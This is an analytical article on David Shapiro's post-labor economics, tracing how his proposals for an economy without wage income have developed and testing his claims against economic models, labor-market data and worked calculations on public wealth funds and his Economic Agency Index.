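# David Shapiro's post-labor economics

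## Shapiro's programme and his claim about human labor

Post-labor economics is David Shapiro's account of an economy in which wages are no longer households' main source of income. Shapiro, an American writer and YouTuber with a background in cloud automation, expects artificial intelligence (AI) and robots to do almost all paid work better and more cheaply than people can. Households would then live mainly on returns from things they own, supplemented by a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. He has developed the idea publicly since 2023 in videos, a Substack newsletter and a book, and has changed his mind about much of it.

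Shapiro came to post-labor economics from information technology. In a self-description reprinted by beSpacific, a law and technology blog, he dates his interest in AI to 2009 and says he left a career in large-scale computing infrastructure in early 2023 to work on AI full time. He told the podcast host Jim Rutt in the summer of 2025 (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 317*) that GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, had drawn him in. He believed then that AI would kill everyone unless enough capable people worked to prevent it, and he began retraining GPT-2 and its successor with safety in mind. Futurati Podcast's *This Week in AI (04/14/2023)* (2023) mentions one product of that period, the "heuristic imperatives", which he offered as a way to keep AI systems in line with human interests. Once universities, laboratories and governments had taken up the problem, he turned to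 a question audiences kept asking him, which was what AI would do to their jobs. He learned economics by reading, and his November 2024 essay *What do I mean when I say "Post-Labor Economics" anyways?* names Harvey, Sowell and Piketty among the authors he read.

### Three sources of household income

Shapiro sorts household income into wages, capital income and transfers. Capital income is what people earn on things they own, such as shares, bonds and rental property. Transfers are payments from government, but in *Who Owns the Automated Future?*, a July 2026 interview with the Fourth Founding Project, a techno-progressive group, Shapiro also includes public services such as schools and buses. Wages are by far the largest source of income for most households, while capital income makes up a much larger share for those with the highest incomes.

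If wages shrink, capital income and transfers have to grow by as much, or households will have less to spend and automated firms will run short of customers. Lower wages would also reduce government revenue, since by Shapiro's figure income and payroll taxes bring in at least four-fifths of US federal revenue. He prefers capital income to transfers, arguing that a government can stop a payment more easily than it can take away property.

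One can accept the arithmetic, but the conclusion depends on the "if". That condition is broader than it looks, because wages can become too low to support households even while most people still have jobs. Shapiro pointed out to Rutt that software developers who retrain as plumbers or heating technicians add to the supply of tradespeople, which lowers pay in the trades. The share of income that comes from wages would therefore come closer to settling the question than a count of surviving occupations.

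### From a campus talk to Labor Zero

One of the first public versions of Shapiro's programme was "Post AGI Economics", a YouTube video from November 2023. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) In *Understanding Post-Labor Economics in Six Easy Steps*, Shapiro says the video grew out of a talk he gave at Clemson University and the questions students asked there. It became his most popular video, but by July 2025 he was advising readers not to watch it because it was "horribly out of date".

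The manifesto followed on 9 November 2024, according to Personal Learnings' *David Shapiro*, a third-party index of his newsletter. Video Highlight's *A Post-Labor Economics Manifesto*, a machine-made summary of the video version, lists eleven proposals, most of them about decentralization. Shapiro wanted the lowest capable level of government to make decisions, businesses to have local private owners, and no organization to grow too powerful for competitors to discipline. He also wanted to prioritize automating human labor, even where that meant rewriting the licensing laws for doctors and lawyers. He required any replacement for the present order to raise output by more than the present order does, let existing elites profit, and proceed in small, measurable steps. He hoped his book, with the working title "The Great Decoupling", would become a *Wealth of Nations* for this century, and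 he opened a public repository where volunteers could edit and correct the manuscript.

In those months his remedy was largely technological. In a September newsletter, Shapiro (2024) encouraged followers to vote for politicians who support blockchain, a type of shared ledger that no single party controls. The November essay proposed that everything of economic value, from a local coffee shop to the solar panels on a neighbor's roof, would have tokens, digital certificates of part-ownership that anyone could trade. Each person would start with UBI as seed capital, and an AI agent would invest it according to that person's preferences. At this point Shapiro accepted the more familiar remedies, UBI and distributed ownership of automated production, at most as transitional measures. He wrote that they "merely create artificial mechanisms for distributing purchasing power".

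By July 2025 the programme had become a six-part framework covering the history of automation, the decline of labor, power and the social contract, measurement, policy, and life after work. Rutt put the full series at about 250 pages, and Shapiro described it to him as a dress rehearsal for the book. By then Shapiro had given blockchains a more political role. He told Rutt that they might help replace the bargaining power workers get from their ability to withhold labor, but conceded that most people in the cryptocurrency business are grifters.

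On 30 December 2025, Shapiro announced Labor Zero (also written Labor/Zero), a movement to abolish the need for human labor. Personal Learnings summarizes its founding essay as an attack on "laborism", the belief that work must survive as a necessity, a virtue or an identity. A Kickstarter campaign raised money for the book. On 14 April 2026, with 48 hours to go, Shapiro called the campaign "already massively successful" in *Post-Labor Economics*, his newsletter's page for the subject. In *Post-labor Economics explained in 10 minutes*, Shapiro (2026) announced on 27 September that the book was available for pre-order on Amazon as "Labor Zero".

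By the July 2026 interview, Shapiro's remedy had changed. It now centered on distributed ownership, which he had called artificial twenty months earlier, and tokens and blockchains did not come up. He said a national government should first create a public wealth fund, a publicly owned pool of investments, with constitutional protection against raids by later politicians. Capital accounts for every child and easier routes to employee ownership would come next. He wanted households to hold voting shares in robotics companies, data centers and the power grid, and thought the state should hold some voting shares on the public's behalf.

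This makes the programme easier to judge, because public wealth funds and employee-owned firms have track records, while no country has tokenized its coffee shops. The older strand survives in places. In February 2026 Shapiro still listed decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), bodies whose members govern them through software rules, alongside cooperatives and employee share plans. A March 2026 summary of his ideas in Personal Learnings gives "algorithmic rights" as the substitute for labor's leverage.

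### The argument for substitution

Shapiro's argument that wages will fail starts by comparing machines with people at individual tasks. In *Post-Labor Economics Explained in 8 Minutes* (February 2026), he asks whether a machine is better, faster, cheaper and safer than a person. If it is all four, he holds, labor substitution is inevitable and paying a human becomes economically irrational. His examples from 2024 are a transcription business that still employs typists when software does the job immediately for almost nothing, and a taxi firm whose human drivers get tired and distracted.

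In practice, some of the tests matter more than others. Shapiro told Rutt that robots only need to cost less than people, not surpass them. Rutt, who once ran the internet company Network Solutions, said that a manager compares the price of the machine and its upkeep with the wages it saves, and that quality decides the close cases. He noted that American carmakers found that automation gave them better cars.

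Shapiro's claim then depends on how much cheaper the machine is, and his numbers vary. In November 2024 he defined the post-labor economy as one where automated work is thousands of times more cost-effective than human work. He told Rutt that a humanoid robot costs one to three dollars an hour to run, about the wage in the world's cheapest labor markets. That is well below an American construction worker's wage, but nowhere near a thousandfold saving. The larger figure makes sense for software, where an extra page of transcription costs almost nothing, but much less sense for machines with motors and batteries.

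Shapiro next reduces what people have to sell to strength, dexterity, cognition and empathy. He treats other talents as mixtures of these, such as creativity (cognition with empathy) and salesmanship (empathy with some cognition). Engines and earthmoving machines took over most work that requires strength. Industrial robots began doing work that requires dexterity in 1961, when General Motors installed an arm to lift hot metal parts, and humanoid robots may extend that work beyond the factory. Language models now do cognitive work, and Shapiro cites people's trust in chatbots as doctors and therapists as a sign that empathy is next. Workers who left farms could move to factories, and later to offices. Shapiro argues that once machines cover all four capacities, people will have no other capacity to sell.

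Shapiro gave Rutt a physical argument for expecting machines to get that far. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and today's computers use vastly more energy per operation than thermodynamics requires, so no law of nature rules out a machine that is both smarter and cheaper to run than a brain. The argument is sound, but it shows only that such a machine is possible, not when one might be built or what it would cost.

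Shapiro expects competition to push companies toward having almost no employees. Labor is often a firm's largest cost, so a company that automates can charge less than one that does not, and shareholders reward a smaller payroll. Firms that hold out lose their customers. Rutt compared this to a trap in which each player makes a move that leaves everyone worse off, because not moving would be even worse. Shapiro preferred to call it a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. As early signs he cites Instagram, which had 13 employees and 30 million users when Facebook bought it, and WhatsApp, which had 55 employees for 450 million users. These cases show that a few people can serve an enormous market, but not that total employment falls, since the money users save can pay for other people's work elsewhere.

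The standard reply to forecasts of this type is that technology will create new jobs. Shapiro rejects it, saying, "Technology has never created a new job." He says technology creates goods and services, and people got jobs because nothing else could produce them. He argues that a market needs supply and demand, but no economic law requires a human on the supply side.

Shapiro's slogan has become more absolute over time. In July 2025 he explained that technology lowers costs and frees capital, which lets people demand new things, and that this "usually creates new jobs, but not always". He conceded to Rutt that it sometimes creates jobs directly, since a data center needs staff. The milder wording is more accurate, because if new products have always needed workers, then technology did create those jobs in any ordinary sense. It also doesn't weaken his argument, which only requires that new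 products could stop needing workers. Whether they will is harder to say, because the four tests compare a person with a machine at a single task and leave out what else the machine could be doing. If machines remain limited in number, comparative advantage can make it profitable to keep them on their most valuable work and hire people for the rest, even people who are worse at all of it.

Shapiro accepts that some things will stay scarce, so he chose the term "post-labor" over "post-scarcity", remarking in 2024 that there is only so much Malibu real estate. Speaking to Rutt, he criticized the Silicon Valley idea that AI will make everything free. He argued that intelligence is one input among many, and that when it becomes cheap the bottleneck moves to steel, lithium, lumber, energy and transport. Robots that build robots still need motors, sensors, batteries and chips. His favorite example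 is a house. In the 2024 essay he put labor at 30 to 50 percent of the cost of building one, so even free labor would leave at least half the cost. Goods will therefore still have prices, and a household without wages will need another source of money.

### The paid work he expects to remain

Shapiro expects two kinds of paid work to last. The first, which he calls the authenticity axis, is work that customers want a human to do, such as that of musicians, athletes, celebrities, baristas, and people who offer moral or spiritual guidance. The second, the statutory axis, is work that the law requires a human to do. It includes the work of judges and elected officials, because the public must be able to dismiss or jail whoever holds the power, and the role of owners, because someone has to answer in court when a robot injures a bystander.

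Neither kind fits very well into the four capacities of strength, dexterity, cognition and empathy. Judges hold their position partly because they can be held to account, and concertgoers pay partly for the presence of a person, which is not a skill that a better machine could surpass. People evidently have more to sell than these four capacities, and how much more is an open question that depends on taste and law as much as on engineering.

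The statutory group also looks smaller on inspection, with mostly public offices left in it. Shapiro and Rutt both dismissed the idea that legal liability will protect jobs in ordinary companies. They argued that the injured party would sue the owner, as now, and that keeping a chief executive only to take the blame would serve no purpose. An owner can bear liability without drawing a salary.

Summaries by Personal Learnings include two estimates of the size of the remainder. In April 2025 Shapiro thought that around 20 percent of jobs had systemic protection. In January 2026 he put the ceiling on labor force participation, the share of adults who work or look for work, at about 12 to 15 percent. The two figures nearly agree, because about three in five American adults are in the labor force today, and a fifth of that is 12 percent of all adults.

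He derives the January ceiling from attention. People have a fixed number of waking hours to give to other people, so demand for human performers and hosts cannot grow with productivity as demand for cheap goods can. The result depends a lot on how many customers each worker serves. One streamer can occupy a million viewers, but a private tutor or a companion for an elderly person occupies one at a time. An economy that spent its new wealth on such one-to-one services could employ a great many people. Shapiro expects plenty of activity outside paid work, in politics, culture and family life, and points to the leisured classes of the past, including Charles Darwin.

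### How soon

Shapiro has emphatically predicted that major advances in AI are near. Video Highlight's *David Shapiro*, a list of his videos, includes "AGI is Almost Here!" from 17 September 2024. On 23 January 2026 he published "Recursive Self Improvement is SIX MONTHS away!", about AI that improves its own successors, and six days later "Why AI is slowing down in 2026", about shortages of power and memory chips. Such forecasts are hard to judge without an agreed definition of what they predict. In February 2026, according to Personal Learnings, he called the debate over how to define AGI useless and told readers to watch capabilities instead.

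He expects the economy to change more slowly. In a July 2025 essay, Shapiro expected a post-labor economy between 2040 and 2060, and he told Rutt that robots would probably outdo people at physical work within ten to twenty years. In the same essay he wrote that up to 40 percent of jobs in advanced countries could be automated by 2050, which would leave at least 60 percent of them to people ten years into that period. The January 2026 ceiling is his easiest prediction to test, because the US government publishes the participation rate every month.

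## Economic models and labor-market data on the claim

No prominent economist appears to have answered Shapiro by name, but several have examined the same claim. Anton Korinek comes closest to agreeing with him. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Korinek predicts that artificial general intelligence, if it arrives, will not ultimately reward workers as the Industrial Revolution did. Other economists expect people to keep earning wages, and their oldest argument is comparative advantage.

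### Comparative advantage and its wage ceiling

Suppose an hour of computing can produce 1,000 reports or 100 meals, while a person can produce two reports or one meal in an hour. The machine is better at both, but it gives up ten reports for each meal it makes, while a person gives up only two, so the person has the comparative advantage in meals. As long as computing hours are limited and reports are worth having, it can be profitable to keep the machines on reports and hire people to cook.

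In the same example, there is a limit to what the cook can earn. A meal saves a hundredth of a computing hour, so no employer will pay more than a hundredth of that hour's price for it. The cook can earn up to $50 an hour if a computing hour costs $5,000, but only one cent if it costs $1. Comparative advantage means the cook still has something useful to do, but the wage depends on how scarce computing is. Everyone could therefore have a job and still be unable to live on the pay, which is enough for Shapiro's argument.

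A person earning one cent an hour would not necessarily starve. At $1 per computing hour, machine-made meals could sell for a cent each, so an hour's pay would buy either one meal or ten reports. Without machines, the person could cook one meal or write two reports in that hour. The danger is that some prices would not fall with the price of computing. Rent, for example, would not fall to match a one-cent wage if a data center operator wanted the same land.

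### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to wages as computing becomes abundant. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, makes two assumptions. Computers can do every kind of work if they have enough computing power, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. The amount of any one kind of work that the economy completes is then

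X = L + Q/α

where L is human labor, Q is the computing power assigned to the work, and α is the computing power needed to match one unit of labor. In the example above, α is a hundredth of a computing hour for meals and a five-hundredth for reports.

Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which does not. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality and crafts are probably supplementary. He shows that machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one such task, the amount of it would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and it would hold the economy back until it paid to put machines on it too. From then on a worker is worth only the computing power that he or she saves. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output is

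Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is now all the computing power in the economy, H is the computing power needed to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. Total wages are A times H, which stays fixed while output grows with Q. Labor's share of income is H/(Q + H), and it shrinks toward zero.

Judging by Restrepo's own figures, this limit appears to be far away. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. Even at the low estimate, eight billion brains perform 80,000 times as many operations per second as today's computers. If replacing a worker takes as much computing as a brain performs, the world's computing power would have to double about sixteen times to match those brains.

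Restrepo and Shapiro agree that almost all income would eventually go to owners, but they differ about wages. In Restrepo's model, people keep working and their total pay never falls below its pre-AGI level, because a group of workers could always withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. The wider economy therefore has to pay them at least that much. He concedes that the argument fails if production also needs scarce resources such as land and energy, because the zone would have to compete for them. Shapiro expects these resources to stay scarce. Restrepo replies that the combined total of wages and returns on land and other scarce resources would still rise. That would help workers who own some land, and it brings him close to Shapiro's case for spreading ownership.

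In *Discussion*, a comment on the chapter, the economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain. They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. Workers could lose in the move from today's economy to full automation, especially if machines take over the most expert parts of their jobs. They also worry that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to pay workers less than they contribute.

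Wages also depend on the pace of automation. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, compare the rate of automation with the rate at which the economy can accumulate capital. When automation is slow, speeding it up makes wages grow faster because it puts abundant capital to better use. Beyond a certain rate, investment cannot keep up, and faster automation slows wage growth. Beyond a second, higher rate, wages stop growing and labor's share of income falls to zero. Restrepo finds that wages adjust gradually if computing power limits the pace of automation, but that workers face sudden pay cuts if progress in algorithms does, since firms can then automate a task as soon as it becomes possible.

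The transition may be slow. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Physical work could take longer still. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, often need far more computing than mathematics does. If essential physical tasks are costly enough to automate, people will keep doing them for a long time and labor will keep a share of income. Shapiro's estimate that a humanoid robot costs one to three dollars an hour to run suggests a faster transition, so the cost of capable robots is important to track.

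### Demand for the human touch

Adam Ozimek, chief economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, argues in the group's *AI and the Human Touch* (2026) that customers will keep paying for people even where machines can do the work. His main example is the player piano. It automated piano playing in the 1890s, yet hotels and restaurants still hire pianists. Recorded sound eliminated the jobs of musicians who accompanied silent films, but the United States now has over 200,000 musicians and composers, more than ever. Ozimek conjectures that the human touch is a "normal good", meaning that people buy more of it as they get richer. As evidence, he notes that Americans eat out more than they used to, despite all the labor that restaurants require.

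Musicians make up only about one in 800 American workers, so their example shows that such work can survive but gives little indication of how much of it there could be. Waiters are a better example because there are millions of them. Ozimek describes how the restaurant chain Olive Garden lets customers order and pay on a tablet but keeps staff to greet and serve them. Each waiter can then look after more tables, which could mean more customers or fewer waiters.

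Whether Ozimek's argument also protects wages depends on how customers respond to price. Restrepo assumes that machines can make up for lacking the human touch if they are good enough in other ways, such as a tireless AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly. In that case the wage ceiling still applies, though it may be high. If customers would refuse a machine at any price, there is no ceiling, and pay could rise with customers' incomes. Thompson and his co-authors think sport is like this, because human struggle is part of what spectators pay for.

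### Whether lost wages would dry up demand

Shapiro warns that automated firms could run short of customers, in which case even the owners of the machines would lose. Personal Learnings summarizes this as a "death spiral" in aggregate demand, the total spending on an economy's output.

Suppose automation raises output from 100 to 150 while wages fall from 60 to 15. Profits rise from 40 to 135, because owners receive whatever workers do not. Total income is also 150, enough to buy everything the economy makes. Demand falls short only if owners leave part of their profits unspent and uninvested. If they spent or invested 100 and left the other 35 idle, firms would have unsold goods and would cut production.

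Such shortfalls happen in recessions, and they could become more common if income moves to rich households, which save more of it. But governments can spend more and central banks can cut interest rates, so a shortfall need not become a spiral. The economy would produce a very different mix of goods and services, as supermarkets lost customers and companies that build data centers gained them. AI investment is now large enough to dominate some statistics on capital spending, the economist Jed Kolko said in EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026).

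Shapiro has since described a future that does not fit the death spiral. *Techno-Feudalism and the Neo-Bourgeoises* (Shapiro, 2026) sets out the strongest case that AI will end capitalism. In it, Shapiro writes that automated producers would face "zero effective demand because the population lacks income". In the next sentence he warns of techno-feudalism, where "a tiny elite trades among themselves" and everyone else drops out of the economy. These claims contradict each other, because an elite that trades creates demand. Shapiro had already raised this scenario a week earlier in an essay called "Technofeudalism is the Default Trajectory".

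The point about demand holds in the second scenario, and the outlook for households is worse, because owners who can sell to one another have no commercial reason to pay everyone else a dividend. Supporters of a dividend would have to win it through politics.

In recent modeling, too, output grows while labor's share of income falls. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, presents three scenarios. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth rises to 15 percent a year, labor's share drops from 60 to 45 percent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Output would have to grow by a third to offset the smaller share, which takes just over two years at 15 percent growth. Total wages could then recover, but people who had lost their jobs would receive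 none of them.

### Shapiro's evidence from the past

Shapiro says that work has been in decline since the 1950s and that AI will continue the trend. In his July 2025 essay, he notes that 97 percent of American men aged 25 to 54 were working or looking for work in 1953, and 89.2 percent in May 2025. These numbers match official figures. But over the same period, the rate for women of that age rose from under 40 percent to about 78 percent. The share of all Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job rose from about two-thirds in 1953 to about 80 percent in 2025, slightly below the record of almost 82 percent in 2000. Shapiro also gives women's participation at all ages as 62.3 percent, "and similar for men", but that is the rate for both sexes together. The rate is about 57 percent for women and about 68 percent for men.

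Labor force participation among all adults fell from 67.3 percent in 2000 to 62.3 percent in June 2025, largely because the population aged. Shapiro cites this trend to support his prediction that participation will fall to 12 to 15 percent, but at that pace the decline would take more than two centuries.

Shapiro's count of factory jobs is right. The United States had about 19.5 million in 1979 and 12.75 million in June 2025. But he exaggerates when he says factory output more than tripled in that time. The Federal Reserve's index shows it roughly doubled.

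His claim that automation caused 87 to 88 percent of the factory job losses between 2000 and 2010 is much weaker. It matches a calculation that Michael Hicks and Srikant Devaraj of Ball State University published in 2015. They estimated how many workers factories would have needed in 2010 if productivity had stayed at its 2000 level, and attributed the difference from actual employment to productivity growth. Susan Houseman, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, objects that productivity can rise without automation. Official statistics count a faster computer as more output, so productivity in computer manufacturing soared as chips improved. Output per remaining worker also rises when a company moves its most labor-intensive work abroad, which makes jobs that went overseas look like losses to automation. Houseman finds little evidence that automation caused the steep losses after 2000, and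 attributes a much larger role to trade.

Labor's share of income is better evidence for Shapiro, because it covers the whole economy. He says the US share fell from 63 percent in 2000 to about 57 percent in 2016, which is close to official estimates. In 2025, the government's main measure reached its lowest level since 1947. His worldwide figures show a much smaller fall, from about 54 percent in 1980 to 52.4 percent in 2024. He says the worldwide share has dropped 1.6 points since 2004, which implies that it did not fall between 1980 and 2004. Pay can also rise while labor's share falls, if total income grows fast enough.

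Shapiro's own history of farming shows why a long decline in some jobs does not mean that paid work is ending. By his figures, agriculture employed 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and about 2 percent in 2000. Yet a larger share of adults had jobs at the end of the century than in the 1950s, because other industries hired them. Shapiro answers that AI will also be able to do whatever work people move to next. He may be right, but the history of farm and factory jobs cannot confirm that prediction.

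### AI and jobs since 2022

On 1 August 2025 Shapiro said he had evidence that AI and automation had already eliminated 300,000 to 500,000 jobs in the United States that year. In his July essay he had cited a journalist's count of 94,000 technology layoffs over twelve months. According to a JPMorgan Chase figure in Tom's Guide's *AI will 'result in the great disemboweling of white-collar jobs'*, employers cited AI in about 55,000 of the more than 1.1 million job cuts they announced in 2025. Shapiro's estimate, which covers only seven months, is about five to nine times the 55,000 cuts attributed to AI.

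Announced layoffs are a poor measure, though. Companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and they can automate without firing anyone by leaving jobs unfilled. Shapiro's total also includes older kinds of automation and leaves out jobs that AI creates. Semafor's *AI is not yet driving US job losses* (2026) cites an estimate by The Economist that AI has added 1 million US jobs. If that is roughly right, the net effect on employment could be positive.

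The most detailed evidence comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at companies that use the payroll firm ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could affect. They found no sign of job losses across the whole economy. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment at these companies grew about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed group grew about 4 percent.

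Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and base pay did not adjust. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it to assist their own work.

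This looks like an early stage of what Shapiro predicts, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* (2026) attributes youth unemployment to a broad slowdown, citing weak seasonal hiring of teenagers in industries that AI barely affects. A slowdown could explain why young people in general are struggling, but not easily why those in exposed occupations have done so much worse than others their age.

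Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, gives a reason why junior staff might be affected first. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he estimates that AI could do 95 percent of his work as a junior member of the council in the 1990s, which was mostly analysis and writing. As chair, he spent his time briefing the president, testifying to Congress and attending meetings, which he thinks AI cannot do. He believes about ten people with AI could now do most of what his staff of 35 did.

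Broader statistics offer less support for Shapiro's claim. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. Government figures in JBizNews' *AI Job Losses Show Up in Federal Data* support him slightly more. Employment in 18 exposed occupations fell by 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8 percent. Excluding medical secretaries, whose numbers are rising with demand for health care, employment in the exposed occupations fell by 1.6 percent.

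Kolko, a former US under secretary of commerce, told EconoFact in July 2026 that most careful comparisons find no meaningful difference between workers who are exposed to AI and those who are not. He also gave reasons such comparisons could miss an effect. Researchers disagree about which occupations are exposed, and their measures are out of date by the time they publish. Exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI, such as how much remote work they allow. And the largest effects may come only after companies reorganize around the technology, which can take years.

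The Wall Street Journal brought Korinek, David Autor of MIT and Martha Gimbel of Yale's Budget Lab together for a debate in June 2026. Autor said that technology "automates, it complements and it creates", according to MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*. Gimbel and her colleagues, writing for Brookings, had found that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Their finding is compatible with Korinek's prediction about what would happen once AI can do nearly all human work, because they studied a period when it could do only some of it.

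## Ownership, dividends and basic income, compared with other thinkers' plans

If machines take over nearly all paid work, people will lose bargaining power along with their wages. Employers who need workers have to negotiate with them because they can quit or strike. People who live on government payments have no similar threat to make, but the government can threaten to cut them off. Shapiro made this point about basic income in his July 2026 interview, and it is his main reason for wanting people to own assets as well.

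Shapiro extends the argument from employers to the state. He wrote in February 2026 that governments have needed people to produce, pay taxes and fight, and that a government that no longer needs them could neglect them or do much worse. As historical evidence, he cites the Black Death, which made labor scarce in Western Europe, raised wages and loosened feudal ties. But he notes that serfdom tightened in Eastern Europe, so scarcity gives workers leverage only where law and politics let them use it.

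Pensioners are a harder case for Shapiro. They can't strike, and many live mostly on Social Security, yet Congress rarely cuts their benefits because they vote. He argued on The Jim Rutt Show that democratic rights and property rights both erode once labor loses its leverage. If he is right, his remedy is in danger too, because owning shares is a property right.

Shapiro (2025) also raises more practical objections to relying on basic income in *Post-Labor Economics Lecture 03*. He mentions people who lost benefits because the government had wrongly recorded them as dead, and warns that a hostile party could end payments out of cruelty. He still wants a permanent basic income, because people need time to build up capital. Cities or counties, states and the federal government would each pay one, so no single government could stop all of it. But he thinks it should never be the largest part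 of anyone's income.

### The ownership plan

The largest part would come from ownership, starting with the public wealth fund. Under Shapiro's July 2026 plan, a company would contribute 1 percent of its shares each year for up to ten years, in place of some of its taxes. He would cap the public's stake at 5 to 10 percent to avoid a takeover. The fund would also receive part of the revenue from public resources such as radio spectrum.

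Each year the fund would divide its surplus equally, so a bad year would bring a smaller dividend or none. Shapiro considers this an advantage over fixed benefits because the government never promises money it doesn't have. It is also a risk for households without wages, and the basic income would have to support them through a crash.

Shapiro would also spread private ownership. The capital accounts for children, an idea he credits to the economists Darrick Hamilton and William Darity, would reinvest their returns by default. Employee ownership trusts, which Britain already has, would buy companies from retiring owners on behalf of the staff. He hopes that workers who own shares will accept the automation of their own jobs. That could work during the transition, but if companies end up with almost no employees, as he predicts, employee ownership will reach almost nobody unless the trusts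 buy the companies before the jobs disappear.

Shapiro wants to replace taxes on wages with taxes on data centers, robots, power plants and chip factories. He borrows his reasoning from Henry George, the nineteenth-century economist who wanted to tax land. A data center resembles land in that its owner can't move it once it is built. But the owner can build the next one elsewhere, and robots are easy to move.

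In *Post-Labor Economics Update* (May 2025), Shapiro proposed a more scattered system. He listed 16 sources of property income, including credit union dividends, shares for loyal shoppers, and royalties on personal data and stored carbon, all paid through people's banks. He argued that AI's profits would appear in too many places for one national fund to capture. He described every scheme as already legal or operating somewhere, but conceded later in the piece that some need new laws. The payments can be tiny, as with the credit union in his example, which paid its members about $13 each in 2024.

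Shapiro's blockchain proposals of July 2025 are more about control than income. Public ledgers would expose government spending, and software would pay out dividends automatically so that politicians could not interfere. He acknowledges that large token holders could dominate any votes and that hackers have broken into such systems. A court would also still have to make a robot company hand over its profits, because software can't.

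### How much the fund would pay

Shapiro has not said how large a dividend his fund could pay. The table below shows the annual dividend for companies worth $20 trillion, a round number chosen for illustration, and then for the same companies if AI makes their shares ten times as valuable. It assumes the fund pays out 4 percent of its value each year to 340 million people.

| | At $20 trillion | After a tenfold rise |
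|---|---|---|
| Value of the companies | $20 trillion | $200 trillion |
| Public stake of 10 percent | $2 trillion | $20 trillion |
| Yearly payout at 4 percent | $80 billion | $800 billion |
| Dividend per person | about $235 a year | about $2,350 a year |
| Stake needed to pay everyone $1,000 a month | 510 percent | 51 percent |

A basic income of $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, more than half of current federal spending. A fund paying out 4 percent a year would need about $102 trillion to cover this, five times the value of all the companies in the first column. If those companies rose tenfold in value, such a fund would be possible, but the public would have to own half of them, and Shapiro caps public ownership at a tenth.

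Even the $235 would cost the government money. One percent of $20 trillion is $200 billion, so if companies get full tax relief for the shares they contribute, the government gives up that much revenue every year for ten years. It could instead send each person nearly $590 a year for the same decade. The exchange pays off only if the shares rise a lot, which Shapiro expects.

Shapiro's example of a young adult's finances has a similar problem. In the May 2025 essay, an 18-year-old receives $1,200 a month in basic income and $3,000 a year in property income, and can live without working after 20 to 25 years. If this person reinvests the whole $3,000 every year and earns 5 percent above inflation, the account holds about $143,000 after 25 years. Withdrawing 4 percent of that provides about $5,700 a year. With the basic income and the $3,000 in property income, the total at age 43 is about $23,000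 a year. Basic income makes up 62 percent of it, although Shapiro says nobody should depend on basic income.

### The Economic Agency Index

To track that dependence, Shapiro has proposed an Economic Agency Index. It splits a region's household income into property income, wages and transfers, and the draft formula in his 2025 lecture is

Score = P + βW − T

where P, W and T are the percentages of income from property, wages and transfers, and β is a weight that makes wages count for less than property. He would then rescale the result to run from 0 to 100. He wants a score for each of the roughly 3,100 US counties, so that local governments can try different policies and compare results.

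If β is 0.5, a county where 70 percent of income comes from wages, 15 percent from property and 15 percent from transfers would score 15 + 35 − 15 = 35 before rescaling. If the wage share then fell to 50 percent, the score would drop to 15 + 25 − 35 = 5 if transfers filled the gap, or rise to 35 + 25 − 15 = 45 if property income did.

Shapiro wants to use federal data on county incomes, but the data classify his own remedy differently than he does. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *County Personal Income* (2026), the official guide to the data, lists Alaska's oil-fund dividend as a government transfer, alongside disaster relief. Shapiro's lecture treats such a payment as property income, even if the government helps manage the fund, because taxes don't pay for it directly. A county that replaced its lost wages with a dividend like Alaska's would therefore score 5 under the official categories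 and 45 under his. He could correct for this, since the bureau estimates Alaska's dividend separately.

A more serious flaw is that a county could raise its score by becoming poorer. If the county with a score of 5 lost all its transfers and nothing replaced them, wages would make up 77 percent of the remaining income and property 23 percent. Its score would rise to about 62, while residents would lose over a third of their income. The index also can't show whether many residents own property or only a few rich residents do. Shapiro warns against relying on any single measure and proposes a second one for how widely people share capital income.

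### Who controls a public fund

Official statisticians have a reasonable case for calling Alaska's dividend a transfer, because Alaskans can't sell their claim on the fund or vote its shares, and legislators decide the size of the dividend. A national fund on the same model would leave households dependent on government again. Shapiro proposes to prevent this by protecting the fund by law and giving households voting shares.

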